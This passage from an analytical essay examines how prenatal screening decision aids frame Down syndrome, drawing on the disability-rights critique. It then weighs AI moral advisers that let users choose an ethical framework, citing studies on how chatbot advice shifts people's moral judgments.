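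For a single decision, reviewers could certify how often a chatbot meets the standard instead of certifying a text. As in the earlier audit of option lists, they would check many test conversations against a list of what every conversation about dementia care should include. If the chatbot mentioned live-in care in all 300 test conversations, reviewers could be about 95% confident that it omits this option in less than 1% of conversations (roughly 3 ÷ 300), as long as the test conversations resembled real ones. They would have to repeat the tests whenever the developer changed the model or its instructions. They should also publish their list so that carers and people with dementia can object to omissions.

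## Decision aids for Down syndrome screening and the disability-rights critique

Publishing a decision aid's contents lets the people it describes object to them. Disabled people and their families have objected to medical descriptions of Down syndrome for more than 30 years. The condition comes from an extra copy of chromosome 21. It usually causes mild to moderate learning delays, and about half of people with it are born with heart problems, which often need surgery in infancy. Their health and abilities vary widely, and no prenatal test can predict how a particular child will fare.

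A pregnant woman first decides whether to have a screening test, which estimates the chance that the fetus has Down syndrome. If the chance is high, she decides whether to have a diagnostic test, which can confirm the condition but carries a small chance of miscarriage. After a diagnosis, she decides whether to continue the pregnancy.

### Anna's four modules

*Development of a Tailored Online Video-Based Assistant to Support Prenatal Screening Decisions* (Preuhs, van Keulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a Dutch aid for couples who find health information hard to follow. Anna, an on-screen assistant, guides them through four modules in Dutch, English or Arabic, using lines the developers wrote in advance.

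| Module | What the couple sees |
|---|---|
| Other people's experiences | 11 animated stories of up to 45 seconds, about having or declining the tests, losing a child, and continuing or ending a pregnancy |
| Information about the tests | Down syndrome, two other chromosomal conditions and physical anomalies, with their effects on child and family; how the blood test and scans work; what the results mean and what can follow |
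| Help me decide | Seven reasons that might matter, such as wanting to prepare for a child with a serious anomaly; space to add others; a summary to print |
| Further questions | 12 questions to save for the counsellor or discard, such as what to do if a partner disagrees |

The developers tested three prototypes with 16 people and rewrote several parts. They first used a title asking couples whether they wanted free tests to see if their baby was healthy, and later changed it to offer support in choosing whether to test for "conditions or anomalies". Testers found the information too negative, partly because of words like "illness" and "handicap". One reason in the third module originally read "A life with a child with Down syndrome would be too heavy for me", followed by the conclusion that the user would like to have screening. The reason now reads "Living with a child with a serious anomaly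 seems too hard for me".

The new sentence no longer leads straight from a fear to a test, but it replaces the name of one condition with "a serious anomaly", a label that people with Down syndrome might reject. A couple who want to prepare for such a child must choose the opposing reason, which uses the same label.

Preuhs and colleagues included people whom designers often leave out, such as fathers and adults who had struggled to read. They list midwives, gynaecologists, researchers and experts on health literacy among their interviewees, testers and advisers, but no one with Down syndrome.

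### What 20 earlier aids contained

In *Decision aids that support decisions about prenatal testing for Down syndrome* (2015), Leiva Portocarrero, Garvelink and colleagues searched for every publicly available aid on this decision and scored the 20 they could obtain against the 16 minimum IPDAS criteria. No aid met all 16, and the median score was 10.

| Criterion | Aids that met it (of 20) |
|---|---|
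| States the decision | 20 |
| Describes the condition | 17 |
| Describes what it is like to live with the consequences of the options | 14 |
| Describes the benefits of each option | 8 |
| Describes the harms of each option | 10 |
| Shows benefits and harms in equal detail | 8 |
| Explains the next steps if the test detects the condition | 19 |
| Explains the next steps if it does not | 4 |

The criterion on equal detail applies to the options, which here are having a test and not having one. None of the 16 criteria requires an even-handed account of life with Down syndrome. The closest is the criterion on living with the consequences, which a paragraph about only heart surgery and special schooling would probably satisfy.

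Probabilities can be framed too. Leiva Portocarrero and colleagues report that about 415 of every 10,000 women screened with the older tests get a positive result and go on to a diagnostic test, which shows that 400 of them are not carrying a fetus with Down syndrome. A positive result therefore meant a chance of about 1 in 28 (15 ÷ 415), though the word "positive" suggests a much higher one. The newer blood test detects over 99% of cases and gives a false alarm in under 1% of other pregnancies, but this doesn't mean that a positive result has a 99% chance of being right. If 17 of the 10,000 women are carrying a fetus with Down syndrome, a false-alarm rate of 0.5% gives 50 false alarms, so a positive result has about a 25% chance of being right. A rate of 0.1% gives 10 false alarms and raises that chance to about 63%. Designers can solve this problem by showing how many women with a positive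 result are carrying a fetus with the condition and how many are not.

### The disability-rights critique

The best-known version of the critique is Erik Parens and Adrienne Asch's *Disability Rights Critique of Prenatal Genetic Testing* (1999), which came out of a two-year project at the Hastings Center, the bioethics institute that published it. Asch's *Disability Equality and Prenatal Testing* (2003) restates its main points. The critique holds that discrimination causes most of the difficulty of living with a disability, but prenatal diagnosis treats the disability itself as the problem to solve. It also holds that rejecting an otherwise wanted child because of a disability suggests that parents can't accept much departure from the child they imagined, and that these parents are often misinformed because they assume a disabled child won't give them what most people hope for in raising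 children.

Asch supported a woman's right to end a pregnancy for any reason, and wanted to change how doctors offer the tests and talk about them. She accepted that a disability can bring pain, fatigue or a shorter life, but she objected to inferring "lacking this ability is bad" from "having it is good". She thought people make this inference partly because they confuse never having had an ability with losing one.

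Asch's opponents accept some of her critique. Peter Singer grants that society makes disability harder, but replies that no reform would let a person paralysed below the waist go ice skating, and he defends parents who want each child to have the best prospects. Mary Ann Baily allowed that a disabled child's life could be fulfilling, but still preferred to avoid the extra difficulty for her child, her family and herself. An accurate decision aid can correct the misinformation that Parens and Asch complained of, but Asch and Baily could both read it and still disagree about how much the remaining difficulties should count.

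### How the critique applies to framing

The critics object most often to describing the condition by its medical problems. The 2015 scan itself introduces Down syndrome with a list that runs from heart defects and hearing loss to depression and aggressive behaviour, followed by one sentence saying that people with the condition can have fulfilling lives. Each item may be true of some people, so the list is an emphasis frame. But such a list reads like a description of one person, and few people will have every problem on it.

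The word "risk" also implies a judgment. Bakke (2013), in *Disabling the Rhetoric of Prenatal Genetic Testing*, analysed six American web articles for pregnant women and found that they used "risk" for the possibility of a disability while playing down the risks of the tests. Thomas and Rothman (2016), in *Keeping the Backdoor to Eugenics Ajar?*, prefer "chance". Both words can describe the same probability, but people rarely speak of the risk of something they would welcome. A woman who would be content to have a child with Down syndrome learns from "high risk" that the designer thinks she shouldn't be content. "Chance" is a better word for an aid because it lets her decide whether the outcome would be unwelcome.

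Designers can also present screening as the expected step. One of Bakke's articles promised readers that most tests "will confirm that everything is just fine", which makes testing sound like part of caring for the baby. Bakke also cites Karpin and Savell, who argued in their analysis of a decision aid for prenatal testing that choosing not to know can come to seem irresponsible. *Theory-based approach to developing an implementation plan* (Agbadjé, Menear and colleagues, 2021) cites an earlier review which found that some women experienced screening as routine care, with no decision to make. *Qualifying choice* describes an argument that a health service bears more responsibility when it makes an unrequested offer than when it answers a woman's own enquiry. An aid that a clinic gives to every pregnant woman is an unrequested offer.

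A decision aid can present raising the child as whatever is left once the tests and procedures are over. If it spends two pages on the diagnostic test and one line on continuing the pregnancy, continuing can look like a failure to act. Thomas and Rothman cite Abby Lippman's view that continuing isn't a real option where society offers disabled children little acceptance or help. An aid can't change those conditions, but it can list the help that exists.

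Agbadjé and colleagues describe a 2017 evaluation of Quebec's screening programme in which half of the women had received no information about continuing or ending the pregnancy after a diagnosis. Bakke's articles also gave abortion little attention and focused on reassurance and preparation. The critics therefore want designers to be more open about both options.

### Whose knowledge counts

Few aids use people with Down syndrome as sources. Anna's account of the conditions comes from government brochures and counsellors' experience, though parents' stories have a separate module. In *Prenatal Genetic Screening, Epistemic Justice, and Reproductive Autonomy*, Knight and Miller think that leaving out people with Down syndrome is an injustice as well as a gap in the information. They use philosopher Miranda Fricker's idea of epistemic injustice, a wrong done to someone as a knower. One form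 is testimonial injustice, in which a listener gives a speaker too little credibility because of prejudice.

Knight and Miller's argument starts from a conflict in the evidence. In a survey of 284 people with Down syndrome, 99% said they were happy with their lives. In another, of about 2,500 family members, roughly 79% of parents said their outlook on life was more positive because of their child. Medical professionals tend to rate such lives lower, and Knight and Miller describe how they may dismiss the difference by supposing that the parents are in denial, afraid of seeming unloving, or unaware of what they are missing. Doctors, meanwhile, often receive more credibility than they merit on questions their training didn't cover, such as what family life will be like. Anna's testers asked that she wear a white uniform so they would recognize her as a counsellor, and the uniform may lend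 the same extra authority to everything she says.

Knight and Miller identify two harms, one to people with Down syndrome and their families when professionals disbelieve them, and one to pregnant women when they decide without relevant information. The harms need different remedies. Adding a sentence to a brochure about how most people with Down syndrome are happy would help pregnant women, but clinicians would still be speaking for people who could speak for themselves.

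The surveys don't prove that the professionals are wrong. The first leaves out people who can't answer a questionnaire, and parents who are struggling may be less likely to respond to the second. Parents may also have adapted to their circumstances. Knight and Miller accept that testimony is fallible and object only to dismissing it without examining it. That seems right, because parents whose children have no disability may have adapted too, and books about parenthood still include their views.

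### What the offer of a test expresses

An aid could describe Down syndrome fairly, with the help of people who have it, and still face the expressivist objection, which concerns the offer of the test itself. *Hostile environments?* quotes the philosopher Susan Wendell's version, that widespread selective abortion sends disabled people the message "we do not want any more like you". In *Disability, Relational Equality, and the Expressivist Objection*, Magnusson (2025) separates the claim that using or providing such tests expresses negative judgments about disabled people from the claim that expressing those judgments wrongs them.

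One reply rejects the first claim because parents have many motives. A couple may fear for their marriage or lack money, and neither worry implies that disabled people matter less. Magnusson answers that a benign motive can rest on a false picture of life with a disabled child, and that an act can carry a meaning the person didn't intend. He thinks the reply works better for parents than for institutions. A government that pays for a screening programme makes one public choice, often with a published reason, and if that reason is to save money on care, the programme is hard to call neutral.

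Another reply separates the disability from the person. Allen Buchanan argued that we devalue disabilities because we value the people who have them, and nobody thinks treating cancer insults cancer patients. *Three models for the regulation of polygenic scores in reproduction* makes the same point with vaccines and with folic acid, taken in pregnancy to prevent neural tube defects. But folic acid lets the same pregnancy continue without the condition, whereas selection replaces one possible child with another. The paper concedes that selection can't separate the embryo from its disability but denies that this makes selection wrong. Magnusson adds that the comparison with cancer assumes disability makes a life worse overall, which is plainly true of some conditions, such as Tay-Sachs, and doubtful for many others.

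Magnusson concludes that disabled people have a legitimate complaint when a state-funded programme marks them as having a lower status, but that other people's complaints can outweigh it, including those of parents with an interest in their children's traits. The complaint is strongest where better social support would remove most of the disadvantage. This is a reasonable middle position, but a designer can't satisfy it by rewording a decision aid, because somebody had already set the agenda by choosing which conditions to test for. She can at least explain why the programme includes Down syndrome, so that users don't take its inclusion as a medical judgment.

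### How doctors deliver the diagnosis

Most women hear about a diagnosis from a person, and that person's manner may matter more than any booklet. In *Non-Directive Prenatal Counseling*, Stephanie Meredith reports on a survey she led of 242 American parents who had received a prenatal diagnosis of Down syndrome between 2016 and 2021. Of these parents, 61% said that their obstetrician had treated the diagnosis as bad news or said sorry, which Meredith counted as bias. Only 17% of those doctors' patients said they had received accurate, current and balanced information that they could understand, compared with 51% of the other doctors' patients.

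All respondents were parents of children with Down syndrome, so the survey leaves out everyone who ended a pregnancy after the diagnosis. Knight and Miller note that most American studies put the share who do so between 60% and 90%. These women might have found an apology kind, or might have had even gloomier doctors. An apology is also weak evidence of bias, since a doctor may say sorry to a patient who has started to cry. Each parent also supplied both measures, so someone who remembers a painful conversation may also remember the information as poor.

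The finding about information is still worrying, since even the doctors Meredith counted as unbiased satisfied only half of their patients. Knight and Miller cite a survey with more direct evidence of steering. Of nearly 500 physicians who had diagnosed Down syndrome before birth, 13% admitted stressing its negative side so that parents would favour ending the pregnancy, and 10% said they had urged parents to end it.

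### When positive information steers

Some American states have responded with laws specifying what information patients must receive after a diagnosis. The bioethicist Art Caplan objected that these laws require a positive spin on Down syndrome and abandon neutrality, the traditional norm of genetic counselling. Meredith replies that the laws call for up-to-date information on the range of outcomes and do not mention positive information. She adds that neutrality can hardly be the norm if most obstetricians present the diagnosis as bad news.

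Meredith's first point answers Caplan's reading of the laws she quotes. Her second shows that many doctors aren't neutral, which is a reason to correct them but doesn't show that the correction is neutral. She says that she has a stake in the question, because she directs a national centre that supplies information on these diagnoses and has a grown child with Down syndrome. On Knight and Miller's argument, her experience makes her a valuable source, but the materials she favours still need the same scrutiny as a doctor's.

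Knight and Miller, who defend abortion rights, give clearer cases of steering in this direction. They report that anti-abortion groups have used information laws to advance their own aims. Indiana's law prevents the state from recognizing materials that mention ending a pregnancy, and some states let counsellors withhold results that conflict with their beliefs. A booklet under a law like Indiana's could contain only true and friendly sentences about Down syndrome and still leave out an option, as the daughter's first opening left out live-in care. Knight and Miller prefer a booklet that covers medical problems, support groups, adoption and termination.

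Stories raise the same difficulty less obviously. Michael Bérubé, whose son has Down syndrome, would tell prospective parents that their lives may become richer than they can imagine, and also more arduous. That is a fair summary, but it comes from someone who raised the child. Women who ended a pregnancy also know something about the decision, and some regret it while others don't. The stories in Anna's first module cover both continuing and ending a pregnancy. The designer still decides how many of each to include, and neither equal numbers nor proportions that match couples' choices would be neutral.

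### What pregnant women said about an aid

In *Use of a patient decision aid for prenatal screening for Down syndrome* (2017), Leiva Portocarrero, Giguère and colleagues showed 46 pregnant women in Quebec a ten-minute film in which a couple and a health professional use a decision aid. They asked what would make the women more or less likely to use it. Of the women, 54% said it would help them think the decision over with their partners, and the same share called it a useful source of information. But 46% mentioned the stress of learning about the risks and benefits of the test, and 33% thought there was too much information. Only five women (11%) said it would help them clarify their values.

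That last figure is weaker evidence than it looks. The questions were open, so the other 41 women simply didn't bring up values. To avoid influencing the women's decisions, the researchers interviewed them after they had decided about screening, and 70% were university graduates. None of the interview questions asked how the aid described Down syndrome. Anna's testers, who worked with the prototypes, objected to the description unprompted.

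### Testing the description itself

Agbadjé and colleagues report that the Quebec team later adapted an aid that had scored 10 out of 16 into one that meets all the minimum IPDAS criteria. This is an improvement because readers learn the harms of each option and what happens after either result. But an aid with a perfect score could still describe the condition as a list of defects, call its probability a risk and quote nobody who has it, because the checklist has no criterion for these choices. It could also describe the condition so cheerfully that it misleads parents about the care their child may need.

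A split ballot could show whether these choices affect decisions. Preuhs and colleagues have registered a randomized trial of Anna but had not reported its results when they described the aid. Comparing couples with and without the aid would show whether it improves their knowledge. To learn whether the description changes what they choose, the researchers would have to randomly assign half the couples to a version of Anna with the original sentence about a life that would be "too heavy" and half to a version with its replacement. Giving real couples a version the developers already think is slanted would be hard to justify, so the researchers might have to ask volunteers about an imagined pregnancy instead.

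Anna's developers could correct that sentence because testers had heard it. A chatbot has no fixed script, and its training text probably includes many articles like the ones Bakke analysed. A designer could audit it by sending repeated messages, half using "high risk" and half "high chance", and counting how often the replies open with medical problems, mention both continuing and ending the pregnancy, or point to accounts by people with Down syndrome. She would need reviewers who disagree to judge which replies are fair, including people with Down syndrome, parents raising a child with the condition and women who ended a pregnancy. Where the reviewers can't agree on a description, she should publish their objections next to the chatbot's score.

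## AI moral advisers that let the user pick the ethical framework

Reviewers of an aid for pregnant women may never agree on one fair description of Down syndrome, because they disagree about what matters. A designer might respond by giving up on a neutral standpoint and letting each user choose her own. In *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, Giubilini and Savulescu (2017) proposed software that recommends what a person ought to do by moral criteria she has entered. Unlike a reflection aid, it gives a verdict, but they hold that the verdict would express the user's values and not the designer's.

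### What the user enters and what the software works out

Proposals for these advisers start from the premise that people often fall short of their own standards. Someone who cares about the environment throws a cup into the wrong bin because she doesn't know what it's made of or where the rubbish goes. With an adviser, she would enter her values, goals or principles, and the software would gather facts, pick out the ones relevant to her criteria, and work out which available option meets those criteria best. It could also rank the other options by how far they comply. A phone app can already find a cheap restaurant nearby, and the adviser would run the same kind of search with a moral criterion added, such as avoiding factory-farmed meat.

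Giubilini and Savulescu model the adviser on the ideal observer in Roderick Firth's 1952 theory. Firth held that calling an act right means that an ideal observer would react to it in a certain way, for instance with approval. The observer knows every non-moral fact, can picture all the facts at once, has no personal interest or passions, judges consistently, and is otherwise an ordinary person. The adviser would also be dispassionate and consistent, and it would favour nobody unless the user told it to. But software can't consider every fact, so the user's values have to determine which facts are relevant. Firth's observer would give everyone the same verdict, whereas the adviser would tell users what they ought to do if they hold certain principles.

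The claim that the adviser respects autonomy depends on users choosing its principles. The adviser would help them act on their own moral views better than they could alone, and they could always ignore its advice. Giubilini and Savulescu expect unwelcome advice to make people think. For example, a user who enters utilitarian principles and is advised to give away half her income might decide to give a third, or decide that she isn't a utilitarian.

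Moral experts would install filters to stop the software from recommending acts such as killing or stealing. The two philosophers also reject ethical relativism and hope the software would eventually lead people towards more objective moral codes, as an adviser and "perhaps even persuader". That hope fits badly with the claim about autonomy, because persuading users requires a view of where they should end up.

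### Choosing a theory or setting one's own principles

Giubilini and Savulescu describe two ways to set the adviser's values. The user could pick a ready-made version, such as one that a Catholic expert has filled with Catholic doctrine. This would suit people who want to be good Catholics but don't know how the doctrine applies to their case. The user could also set her own criteria, if necessary by answering questions about particular situations so that the software could infer her rules.

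A ready-made theory covers situations the user has never thought about, but it brings commitments she might reject if she knew of them. Her own principles are closer to her convictions but leave gaps that the software has to fill. Suppose the daughter who promised never to put her father in a home tells the adviser that she once drove all night to keep her word to a friend. Her story fits a rule about keeping promises and a rule about loyalty to the people she loves equally well. The software will count a move to Elm House as a breach if it applies the rule about promises, but it may recommend the move as the best way to look after him if it applies the rule about loyalty.

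Users who set their own principles may still be choosing from a list the designer wrote. Giubilini and Savulescu, for example, suggest that the software could offer people a range of ethical criteria.

### One decision under three frameworks

Suppose the daughter's adviser offers utilitarianism, Kantian ethics and care ethics. Each version considers the same four options and has the same facts. A competent philosopher might program these verdicts.

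| Framework | What it considers | What it recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | Everyone's wellbeing, added together | Elm House |
| Kantian ethics | Whether she could want everyone to act on her reasons | A live-in carer |
| Care ethics | The relationship, and how her father responds to her now | Sharing his care with relatives and a day centre |

The utilitarian version rates each person's wellbeing over the next year from 0 to 100. At Elm House, the father gets 60 if he settles and 20 if he doesn't. Seven in ten new residents settle, so his expected rating is 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 20 = 48. The daughter gets 70, which brings the total to 118. A live-in carer scores 105, with 60 for him and 45 for her because of the fees. Shared care scores 100 and carrying on alone scores 70.

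The Kantian version asks whether she could want everyone to break such promises when keeping them became hard. Nobody could rely on them if everyone did, which rules out Elm House. Her duty not to ruin her own health also rules out carrying on alone. Hiring a live-in carer meets both duties without relying on relatives who haven't promised to help.

Care ethics starts from relationships of dependence rather than general rules. This version's answer focuses on who her father still recognizes, what calms him, and how she can go on being his daughter as well as his nurse. It recommends sharing the work among people he knows.

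The daughter can get any of three answers by choosing a theory, as promised. The harder problem is that one theory can also give more than one answer. Jeremy Bentham, an early utilitarian, counted pleasure and pain, while many later utilitarians count whether people get what they want. Elm House's 118 points come from Bentham's version, which counts only how the father will feel. The other version also counts his wish not to die among strangers. Elm House leads the live-in carer by 13 points, so the recommendation changes if going against that wish takes more than 13 points off Elm House's score.

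Both readings are faithful to utilitarianism and fit a menu entry that says "choose whatever does the most good." The designer, or an expert she has hired, decides which reading the daughter gets and how much weight to give the wish of a man who may have forgotten it. The designer also decided whose wellbeing to count, and left out the daughter's husband, son and brother, whom a utilitarian would normally include.

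### What the designer decides behind the menu

One objection to these tools is that the user picks the framework but the designer makes the other choices, starting with which theories to list. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, Google DeepMind researchers De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) had a small language model argue about dilemmas from classic novels under five frameworks: Kantian ethics, utilitarianism, virtue ethics, care ethics and social contract theory, which judges rules by whether people could agree to live under them. The researchers wanted varied arguments for training rather than a menu for users, but a designer could easily offer the same five.

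All five are standard in Western philosophy courses. An adviser based on Confucian ethics, which treats devotion to parents as a root of morality, might start by asking what the brother is doing for his father. One based on Ubuntu, a southern African tradition holding that a person is a person through other people, might treat the decision as one for the wider family. Short menus also tend to leave out Buddhist, Islamic, Jewish and Hindu ethics. Even within Western philosophy, they often omit W. D. Ross's view that people have several basic duties, including keeping promises and preventing harm, with no fixed ranking among them. Ross's view may be the closest match to what the daughter already thinks. As with any option list, she cannot tell from the menu what was left out.

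The designer of such an adviser has to summarize each theory in a line or two. "Follow the rules, whatever the results" and "Treat every person as someone whose choices matter" both describe Kant's ethics, but the second will probably attract more people. Users who have read Kant can discount such emphasis frames, but these advisers are mainly for people who haven't.

Users who don't know the ethical theories will depend most on the default, the framework that applies unless they change it. Giubilini and Savulescu accept that few people think of themselves as utilitarians or Kantians, and that some wouldn't know the words. Their solution is for the software to ask users questions instead of having them pick a theory. This removes the default theory, but the designer still chooses the questions.

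The designer must also decide how the software turns a theory into a verdict. If a language model does this, its training may affect the advice as much as the theory does. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained a model by rewarding arguments that it judged better than its own other attempts. With training, its answers used "must" and "should" more often and "because" and "though" less often. Of the stylistic features that reliably changed, 86% moved in the same direction under all five frameworks, and Kantian vocabulary became rarer even in the model's Kantian arguments. The experiment used one small model and no human users, and it measured style more closely than moral content. Still, a user who switched frameworks in a tool built on such a model would get advice in much the same firm style each time.

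That manner can look like good judgment. Reversing the order of the options changed the trained model's verdict in 6.6% of ambiguous cases, down from 14.3% before training. But the trained model accepted the user's framing more often (7.5%, up from 5.2%) and was slightly worse at identifying the morals of fables. Giubilini and Savulescu list consistency among the adviser's virtues, but these results show that a model can become more consistent without judging better.

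Principles can also conflict. If the daughter enters "keep promises" and "protect vulnerable people", the software must weigh them, rank them or refuse to answer. Ranking options by how well they comply with her principles requires a common scale, which raises the same difficulties as the weighting sliders. The filters need the same kind of judgment. Before she has chosen any framework, a sensible rule against advice that endangers a vulnerable adult might exclude continuing care at home, because her father could fall there.

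Designers can reduce these problems by listing both readings of utilitarianism, publishing the rules that turn theories into verdicts, and letting users add a framework. But each added option makes the menu longer and harder to choose from without help, and whoever gives that help will influence the choice.

### Whether people have a framework to enter

Drawing on psychology, Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022) argue in *Artificial Moral Advisors* that Giubilini and Savulescu wrongly assume each person has one stable set of values. They think people rebuild their moral priorities to suit the situation, and that no one is ever free enough of bias to enter her "true" values. The daughter might stress wellbeing if she set up the adviser after a sleepless night and stress promises if she did it on her father's birthday. Liu and colleagues also think this flexibility is often useful, because it lets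 people respond to situations they didn't foresee.

Giubilini and Savulescu would probably answer that people who change their priorities because they are tired are failing by their own standards, and that the adviser should correct this. That is a fair reply about tiredness, but it doesn't cover the daughter who changes her mind because her father has started leaving the gas on. The settings alone can't show whether she has lost sight of a value or learned something. An adviser could ask her, but its designer would have to decide when and how to ask.

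Liu and colleagues also object that a person's reaction to advice is a moral judgment, open to the same biases as any other. People tend to accept recommendations that agree with them and reject the rest, so software that learned from those reactions could reinforce what its user already thought. A menu of frameworks makes it easier for the daughter to confirm her own view, because she can try frameworks until one gives the answer she wanted.

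They compare the user with a young man in an example of Jean-Paul Sartre's, who is torn between going to war for a cause and staying with his mother, who lives only for him. If he asks a priest for advice, he already has some idea what that priest will say, so he has partly chosen the answer by choosing the adviser. On this view, nobody can hand over a moral decision, because picking the adviser and acting on the advice are both the person's own choices. The example supports part of the claim about autonomy, since the daughter remains responsible for what she does. But she knows less about her adviser than the young man knows about his priest, because when she picks "utilitarian" she doesn't know whether the AI will count her father's old wish.

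Liu and colleagues also point out that the adviser suits some theories better than others. A utilitarian cares mainly about results, so she can accept a good recommendation from any source. Kant holds that a moral agent must govern herself by her own reason, and virtue ethics holds that she must develop the practical wisdom to judge each situation. A Kantian or a virtue ethicist could therefore object to using the adviser at all, even when it is set to her own theory. A designer who makes a tool that issues verdicts has already favoured utilitarianism, whichever frameworks she lets the user pick.

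They see more promise in a narrow adviser for doctors, because medical ethics has a widely taught framework of four principles: respecting autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and being just. Those principles conflict as well, but doctors at least know the principles and can argue with the result.

In *Ethical Issues with Artificial Ethics Assistants*, O'Neill, Klincewicz and Kemmer (2022) consider software that helps people act on their own values, mostly when shopping or eating, and conclude that nobody can personalize it completely. Companies, engineers and standards bodies all make choices that no user could trace, including the format in which the software presents options. A user could look at every recommendation and still be unable to tell whether the tool was serving her values or someone else's. They add that using it may unintentionally change her core values, or may keep her from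 changing as much as she would have on her own.

Defenders of the adviser could say that a priest's training also reflects decisions his parishioners never see, and that someone who refuses the software will still be influenced by friends, advertising and habit. This is a good reply to anyone who demands an adviser free of outside influence, but a weaker defence of the autonomy claim that the advice would be the user's own. One company's reading of utilitarianism could also reach millions of people, whereas parishioners can hear priests disagree with one another.

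### Inspiring people instead of instructing them

O'Neill and colleagues also worry that users will act on advice without understanding the reasons for it. In their example, Flora wonders whether to eat a chicken dish her grandmother has cooked. If she eats it only because the software recommends it, without seeing that accepting it shows respect, her act may have less moral worth, and she will be no better prepared next time.

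Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, distinguish authority machines, which tell people what is right, from inspiration machines, which get them to work it out. The difference is like that between a friend who tells you it's raining and one who points to the window so you can look for yourself. They define moral enhancement as improving people's motives, which obeying advice doesn't do. They classify the artificial moral adviser as an authority machine, and think that asking for the user's values makes matters worse, because people tend to consider their own values superior. Users will therefore trust advice based on those values, and may feel that their moral work is done once they have filled in the settings.

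Landes and colleagues prefer Lara and Deckers's idea of a Socratic assistant, which questions people about their beliefs rather than telling them what to do. Instead of telling the daughter "Keep your promise," it might ask her, "What was he afraid of when he asked you?"

This would probably reduce blind obedience and help her explain her decision to her brother. It wouldn't remove the designer's values, because the designer still chooses where to direct her attention. "What was he afraid of?" leads her towards the promise, as it did in the second of the two openings. Landes and colleagues recognize part of this problem when they note that a question such as "are you sure you want to order steak?" can carry an instruction. Giubilini and Savulescu could add that their adviser already inspires people to some extent, because surprising advice makes them re-examine their principles, but their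 proposal doesn't ensure that people will do this instead of simply obeying.

### How a chatbot's principles changed its users

The autonomy claim assumes that the user's values shape the advice. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the advice also shapes the user's values. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4o either deontological principles, which rest on rules and duties, or utilitarian ones. In the first study, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with one of the two chatbots, assigned at random, and judged it again. Two weeks after that, they judged the dilemmas once more without a chatbot.

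The researchers measured deontological and utilitarian inclinations separately. In ten of the dilemmas, a harmful act leads to the better overall outcome, so the two theories disagree. In the other ten, a similar act doesn't, and both theories reject it. The standard method works as follows:

utilitarian score = share of harmful acts rejected when the theories agree − share rejected when they disagree

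deontological score = share rejected when the theories disagree ÷ (1 − utilitarian score)

Someone who rejects nine of ten harmful acts when the theories agree and five of ten when they disagree has a utilitarian score of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 and a deontological score of 0.5 ÷ 0.6 = 0.83. The table shows the groups' average scores, rescaled so that zero is about the average for the whole study.

| Chatbot's principles | Inclination measured | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
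|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | Deontological | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| | Utilitarian | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Utilitarian | Deontological | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| | Utilitarian | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

Each chatbot strengthened the inclination that matched its principles and left the other roughly unchanged. Just after the discussions, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in deontological inclination and 0.98 in utilitarian inclination, both large effects. Two weeks later the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. Lyu and colleagues say that the deontological shift partly faded while the utilitarian one stayed stable, but the scores fell by similar amounts (0.23 and 0.16), so the evidence that the utilitarian shift lasted better is weak.

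This study had no group without a chatbot. Judging the same dilemmas repeatedly might itself change people's answers, but it would affect both groups alike, so the gap between them must come from what the chatbots said. It is less clear what lasted, because people discussed the same dilemmas they later judged alone and may have remembered their answers without adopting a theory. Lyu and colleagues think two weeks is long enough to limit this, but new dilemmas at the final stage would have been a better test.

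The second study, with 274 Americans, included a control group that judged the dilemmas alone. Compared with this group, people who talked to the deontological chatbot had a stronger deontological inclination (by 0.77 standard deviations) and a weaker utilitarian one (by 0.75). The utilitarian chatbot raised utilitarian inclination by 0.67 standard deviations. Everyone then used a scale from 1 to 7 to rate 11 proposed policies, including legal euthanasia, compulsory vaccination, a ban on most gun ownership and the torture of terrorists. By strengthening deontological inclination, the deontological chatbot lowered voting support for all 11 policies and agreement with ten of them, by about 0.2 to 0.5 points. The utilitarian chatbot had no significant effect of this kind.

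These policy results are weaker evidence than the shifts in inclination because they are indirect effects. Each is the product of the increase in deontological inclination that the chatbot caused and the strength of the link between that inclination and policy views. That link is only a correlation. Religious people, for example, may have a strong sense of duty and also oppose abortion for other reasons. Every proposal was also for a new policy, so the results can't show whether participants were averse to these policies or to change itself, which Lyu and colleagues favour as the explanation.

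In both studies the researchers assigned the framework, whereas the artificial moral adviser lets the user choose it. People who knew they were talking to a Kantian chatbot might discount what it said, or they might take in more of it because they already agreed with Kant or had committed themselves by choosing him. If choosing a framework has a similar effect to being assigned one, users who pick one out of curiosity may find two weeks later that it suits them, partly because it has changed them. Their satisfaction would then be poor evidence that they had picked the right one. A researcher could test this by letting people choose a framework, giving a random half an adviser that uses it and the other half a chatbot with no framework, and comparing their answers to new dilemmas some weeks later.

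### Advice without reasons

Many critics want advisers to give reasons, so that people can judge the advice for themselves. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) tested whether reasons make a difference. They asked participants whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley that will otherwise kill five people. Before answering, each participant read advice from ChatGPT for or against sacrificing one life to save five. For half of them, the researchers deleted ChatGPT's argument, leaving only the recommendation.

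| Source named | Reasons given | Would push, after advice in favour | Would push, after advice against |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% |
| A moral adviser | Yes | 75% | 18% |
| A moral adviser | No | 78% | 19% |

People rated advice with reasons as more plausible, but they were no more likely to follow it. Krügel and colleagues think that people find dilemmas unpleasant, welcome any way out, and find justifications afterwards. The results cover 1,269 people who correctly remembered who had advised them and what the advice was, which probably makes the influence look larger than it would among all readers. Every group received advice, so the study doesn't show how far each recommendation moved people from what they would have said alone. The advice dated from December 2022, and by the time of the paper ChatGPT no longer took sides on this dilemma.

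Participants were judging a famous puzzle about strangers, and a few general sentences may have contained little they hadn't thought of. The daughter might pay more attention to reasons about her own father. The experiment still gives designers grounds to doubt that a "show reasons" button would protect users from a framework's influence, even if it helped them understand the advice.

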